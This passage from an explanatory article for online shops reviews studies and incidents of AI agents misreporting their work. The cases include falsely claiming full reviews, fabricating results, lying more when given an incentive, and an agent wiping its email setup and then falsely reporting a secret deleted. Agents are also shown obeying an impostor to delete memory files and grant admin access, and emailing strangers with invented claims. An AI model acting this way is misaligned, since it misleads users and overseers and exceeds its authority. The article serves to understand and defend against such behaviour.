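The first two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. An omission is less serious than a false claim, and models differed in which they produced. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs, but it never simply omitted the gap. Grok-4.6 made that false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and said nothing about the gap in 54. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed the researchers' planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

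Agents also misreport work they could not do. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically guessed results, substituted other sources or fabricated files without telling the user. Changing the prompt to discourage this helped only a little.

How often an agent misreports depends on whether it has a reason to. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,532 tasks in two versions. One was routine, and the other added a reason to misreport, such as a reward, a threatened penalty or a reviewer who would take the agent's word. The agent had the relevant facts in both. Averaged over nine models, misreporting rose from about 10% in the routine version to 51% in the other for tasks that involved tools, and from about 31% to 87% for long tasks with many steps. Grok 4.5's rate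 rose from 3% to almost 100% in the long tasks, so its behavior in routine tasks was a poor predictor of what it would do when it had a reason to misreport.

These percentages come from situations designed to tempt a model, and another model did the scoring, so a shop can't use them to estimate how often its visitors misreport, but the comparison between fields is more useful. When given an inducement, agents misreported in 37.2% of software engineering tasks, where a test can show whether the code works, and in more than 70% of medical, legal and financial tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that easy verification explains the difference, though the tasks also differ in other ways. If they are right, a shop should expect agents to be more accurate about the price of an order, which it can check, than about what happened to Ana's card number.

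Agents also misreport their conduct in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted. Most of those episodes wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust rather than causing damage, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

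In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents more like Ana's. They gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts in an isolated laboratory, where 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to trick or break them. The paper describes individual cases and doesn't estimate how often agents fail.

In one case, a researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, asked it to keep the password secret and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its local email setup, losing its own access to email, and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. In another conversation, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to mute anyone, so it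 couldn't have kept the promise.

### Whether agents obey a false owner

An agent can report its instructions accurately and still be wrong about who gave them. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Discord, a chat service where users can change their display name but not their ID number. A researcher adopted the display name of the owner of an agent called Ash, then made requests that only the owner should make. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the ID was wrong and refused.

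The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted him as its owner. It followed his requests to delete the files that held its memory and persona, change its name and give him administrative access. The owner could have written his own ID number into Ash's instructions, which would have helped on Discord but not in email or on another service.

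Often nobody had to impersonate the owner. Two other agents did most of what a stranger asked, including listing and transferring files. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, after he said time was running out.

The agents resisted cruder attempts. One refused more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags. Two agents also turned down an email whose sender claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They were right to refuse, but they checked the story by messaging that same Discord account. Whoever was using it replied that they were still the agents' creator, as an impostor would have done. The agents also rejected all the other proof the sender offered, such as a photograph, so an owner who really had lost the account couldn't have convinced them.

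For a shop, this means that Ana's agent may write "Ana approved this" in good faith because someone using her name approved it.

### Call centres and strangers' inboxes

Agents may also have made such statements to people outside the laboratory. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, unnamed sources told Axios that some agents had contacted bank call centres. The published accounts leave out how many did so, whether they phoned or used a chat window, and what they said about themselves. Gulf News also attributes the claim only to Axios, so the claim is weak evidence that such contact is common.

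A bank clerk who asks a caller for a date of birth and a recent payment is checking what the caller knows, and an agent with access to Ana's inbox may know both. If the agent instead says it is her assistant, the clerk has only its word. IBTimes UK points out that a customer who has an agent look over her finances may not expect it to move money. So even a truthful "Ana asked me to help with her account" wouldn't establish what she had allowed it to do.

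The evidence about emails to strangers is much better because one operator publishes its records. AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives several models their own computers and email accounts and sets them open-ended goals. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in 2025. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails arrived. Most of the emails contained false statements.

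One series of falsehoods began when the charity Heifer International declined a tool the agents had built to help people check whether they qualified for benefits. One agent told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. Later emails said that Heifer found it valuable, then that Heifer had adopted it, and finally that Heifer was deploying it around the world. A charity that received one of these emails could have learned the truth by asking Heifer, but not from the email alone.

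A truthful email can mislead too. On Christmas Day 2025, AI Village's agents had the goal "Do random acts of kindness", and one of them emailed Rob Pike, a creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike was furious. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's records to reconstruct how the agent had found Pike's address and written the message over several sessions. The email said it came from an AI system and named the sender as Claude Opus 4.5. The model name was accurate, but some readers blamed the model's maker, Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project.

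Other emails come from operators nobody has identified. Fast Company reports that a sender calling itself an autonomous Claude agent emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin about one of his recent papers. After he posted about it, more agents wrote to him. In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published two similar messages in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first sender said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and that its rules forbade it to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. It complained that sites refused it in the same way whether or not it said it was an agent.

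A reader asked whether a person might be pretending to be an agent, and Schneier replied "Possibly", adding that both messages read like AI. Nobody can tell from the style who decided to send them, but some of their content can be checked without trusting the sender. The first message linked to a list of the sites that had blocked the sender and how they did it. The second reported that 8 of 257 sign-up forms on a network of forums contained instructions meant to trip up bots, and it linked to the program used for the count, so anyone can repeat it.

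The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also reported in August 2026 on agents' use of false identities.

### A lie, a mistake, an instruction or a trick

Suppose Ana's agent tells the shop "Ana has approved this order" and she hasn't. The shop sees the same five words whatever the reason.

| Cause | What happened | What a complete log would show | What would help prevent a repeat |
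|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent took Ana's "looks good" about another pair as approval | Her message, about the other shoes | A clearer way for Ana to approve |
| Lie | The agent knew it needed approval, had none, and claimed it to finish the task | A note that approval was missing, then the claim | Changes to the model, and a check it can't skip |
| Operator's instruction | The operator told the agent to say this at every checkout | The instruction | Action against the operator |
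| Manipulation by a third party | A stranger using Ana's name sent the approval | A message from an account that isn't hers | A reliable way to recognise Ana |

The distinction between a lie and a mistake is the hardest to draw, because it depends on intent. Researchers often avoid the question. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report as one that claims success when the record of the work doesn't support it, and deliberately avoids the word "deception". Xu and colleagues use "deception" for a misstatement that serves the agent's goal and contradicts what it has learned from its instructions or tools.

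The emails about Heifer show how hard it can be to tell a lie from a mistake. One agent's memory contained both the rejection and the claim that Heifer had validated the tool, so the model had the correct information when it wrote to other charities. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in its written reasoning and thinks it held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Written reasoning can leave out what drove an answer, so the lack of a stated intention doesn't rule out a lie in the sense that Xu and colleagues use.

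The shop can decline the order without knowing which of the four cases applies, because Ana hasn't approved the order in any of them. The cause does affect what should happen next. If the operator wrote the false statement into the agent's instructions, blocking the operator makes sense. If a stranger fooled the agent, Ana needs a warning, because her agent may be obeying that stranger on other sites too.

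### Logs, confirmation and limits

According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, an agent leaves three kinds of record: a plan and a final report, which the model writes, and a log of the actions that the program carried out. Only the log can be used to check the other two. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation to tie each report to the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and the resulting state of the system.

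The agent that wrote to Rob Pike checked that the number of messages in its Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 before it reported the email as sent. Ash could similarly have avoided its false report about the password by looking in the mailbox on the provider's website.

A log helps a site only if the site can see it and the agent can't rewrite it. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could change any file in their workspace, so a log kept there would deserve little more trust than the agent's own report. Logs also tend to help only after the agent has acted, for example once an order has shipped.

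The shop can ask Ana before the event, and this would catch all four causes in the table as long as the question reaches her. The shop therefore has to use a channel that the agent can neither read nor answer. If the agent manages her inbox, it may answer an email asking "Did you approve this?", and the shop would be repeating the circular check that the two agents made on Discord. A prompt in her bank's app, on a phone the agent can't use, is much safer, especially if it names the shop and the amount. Answering takes up Ana's time, though, so prompts suit large payments better than small ones. Ana also can't tell the shop whether the agent kept her card number, because she doesn't know.

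The third check is to limit what any unverified agent can do, which works even if the site can't tell whether the agent is telling the truth. Using the invented figures from before, suppose each agent places one order and the shop earns $10 on each honest one. The 180 honest agents without credentials bring in $1,800. The 96 dishonest ones would cancel that profit if each cost the shop $18.75, so the shop should cap these orders at a level where a fraud costs it less than that. Among agents with credentials, 720 honest orders bring in $7,200, and the four frauds would have to cost $1,800 each to cancel the profit. The shop could therefore risk nearly 100 times as much on an order that comes with a credential. It would also have to limit repeat orders, because a dishonest agent could otherwise get around the cap by placing 50 small ones.

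The read-only connection that Schwab is developing for outside agents is a stricter limit. It will use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI applications to other services. IBTimes UK notes that the standard doesn't make a connection read-only by itself, so the protection comes from the permissions Schwab sets. Even if an agent falsely claimed that Ana had approved a transfer, it couldn't use the connection to make one.

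A stranger's inbox has no such permissions, so the operator has to set the limit. After the complaints about the email to Pike, AI Village told its agents not to send unsolicited messages. Willison first thought this was a poor substitute for taking away their email accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere. His main objection was that no person had reviewed the emails before they were sent.
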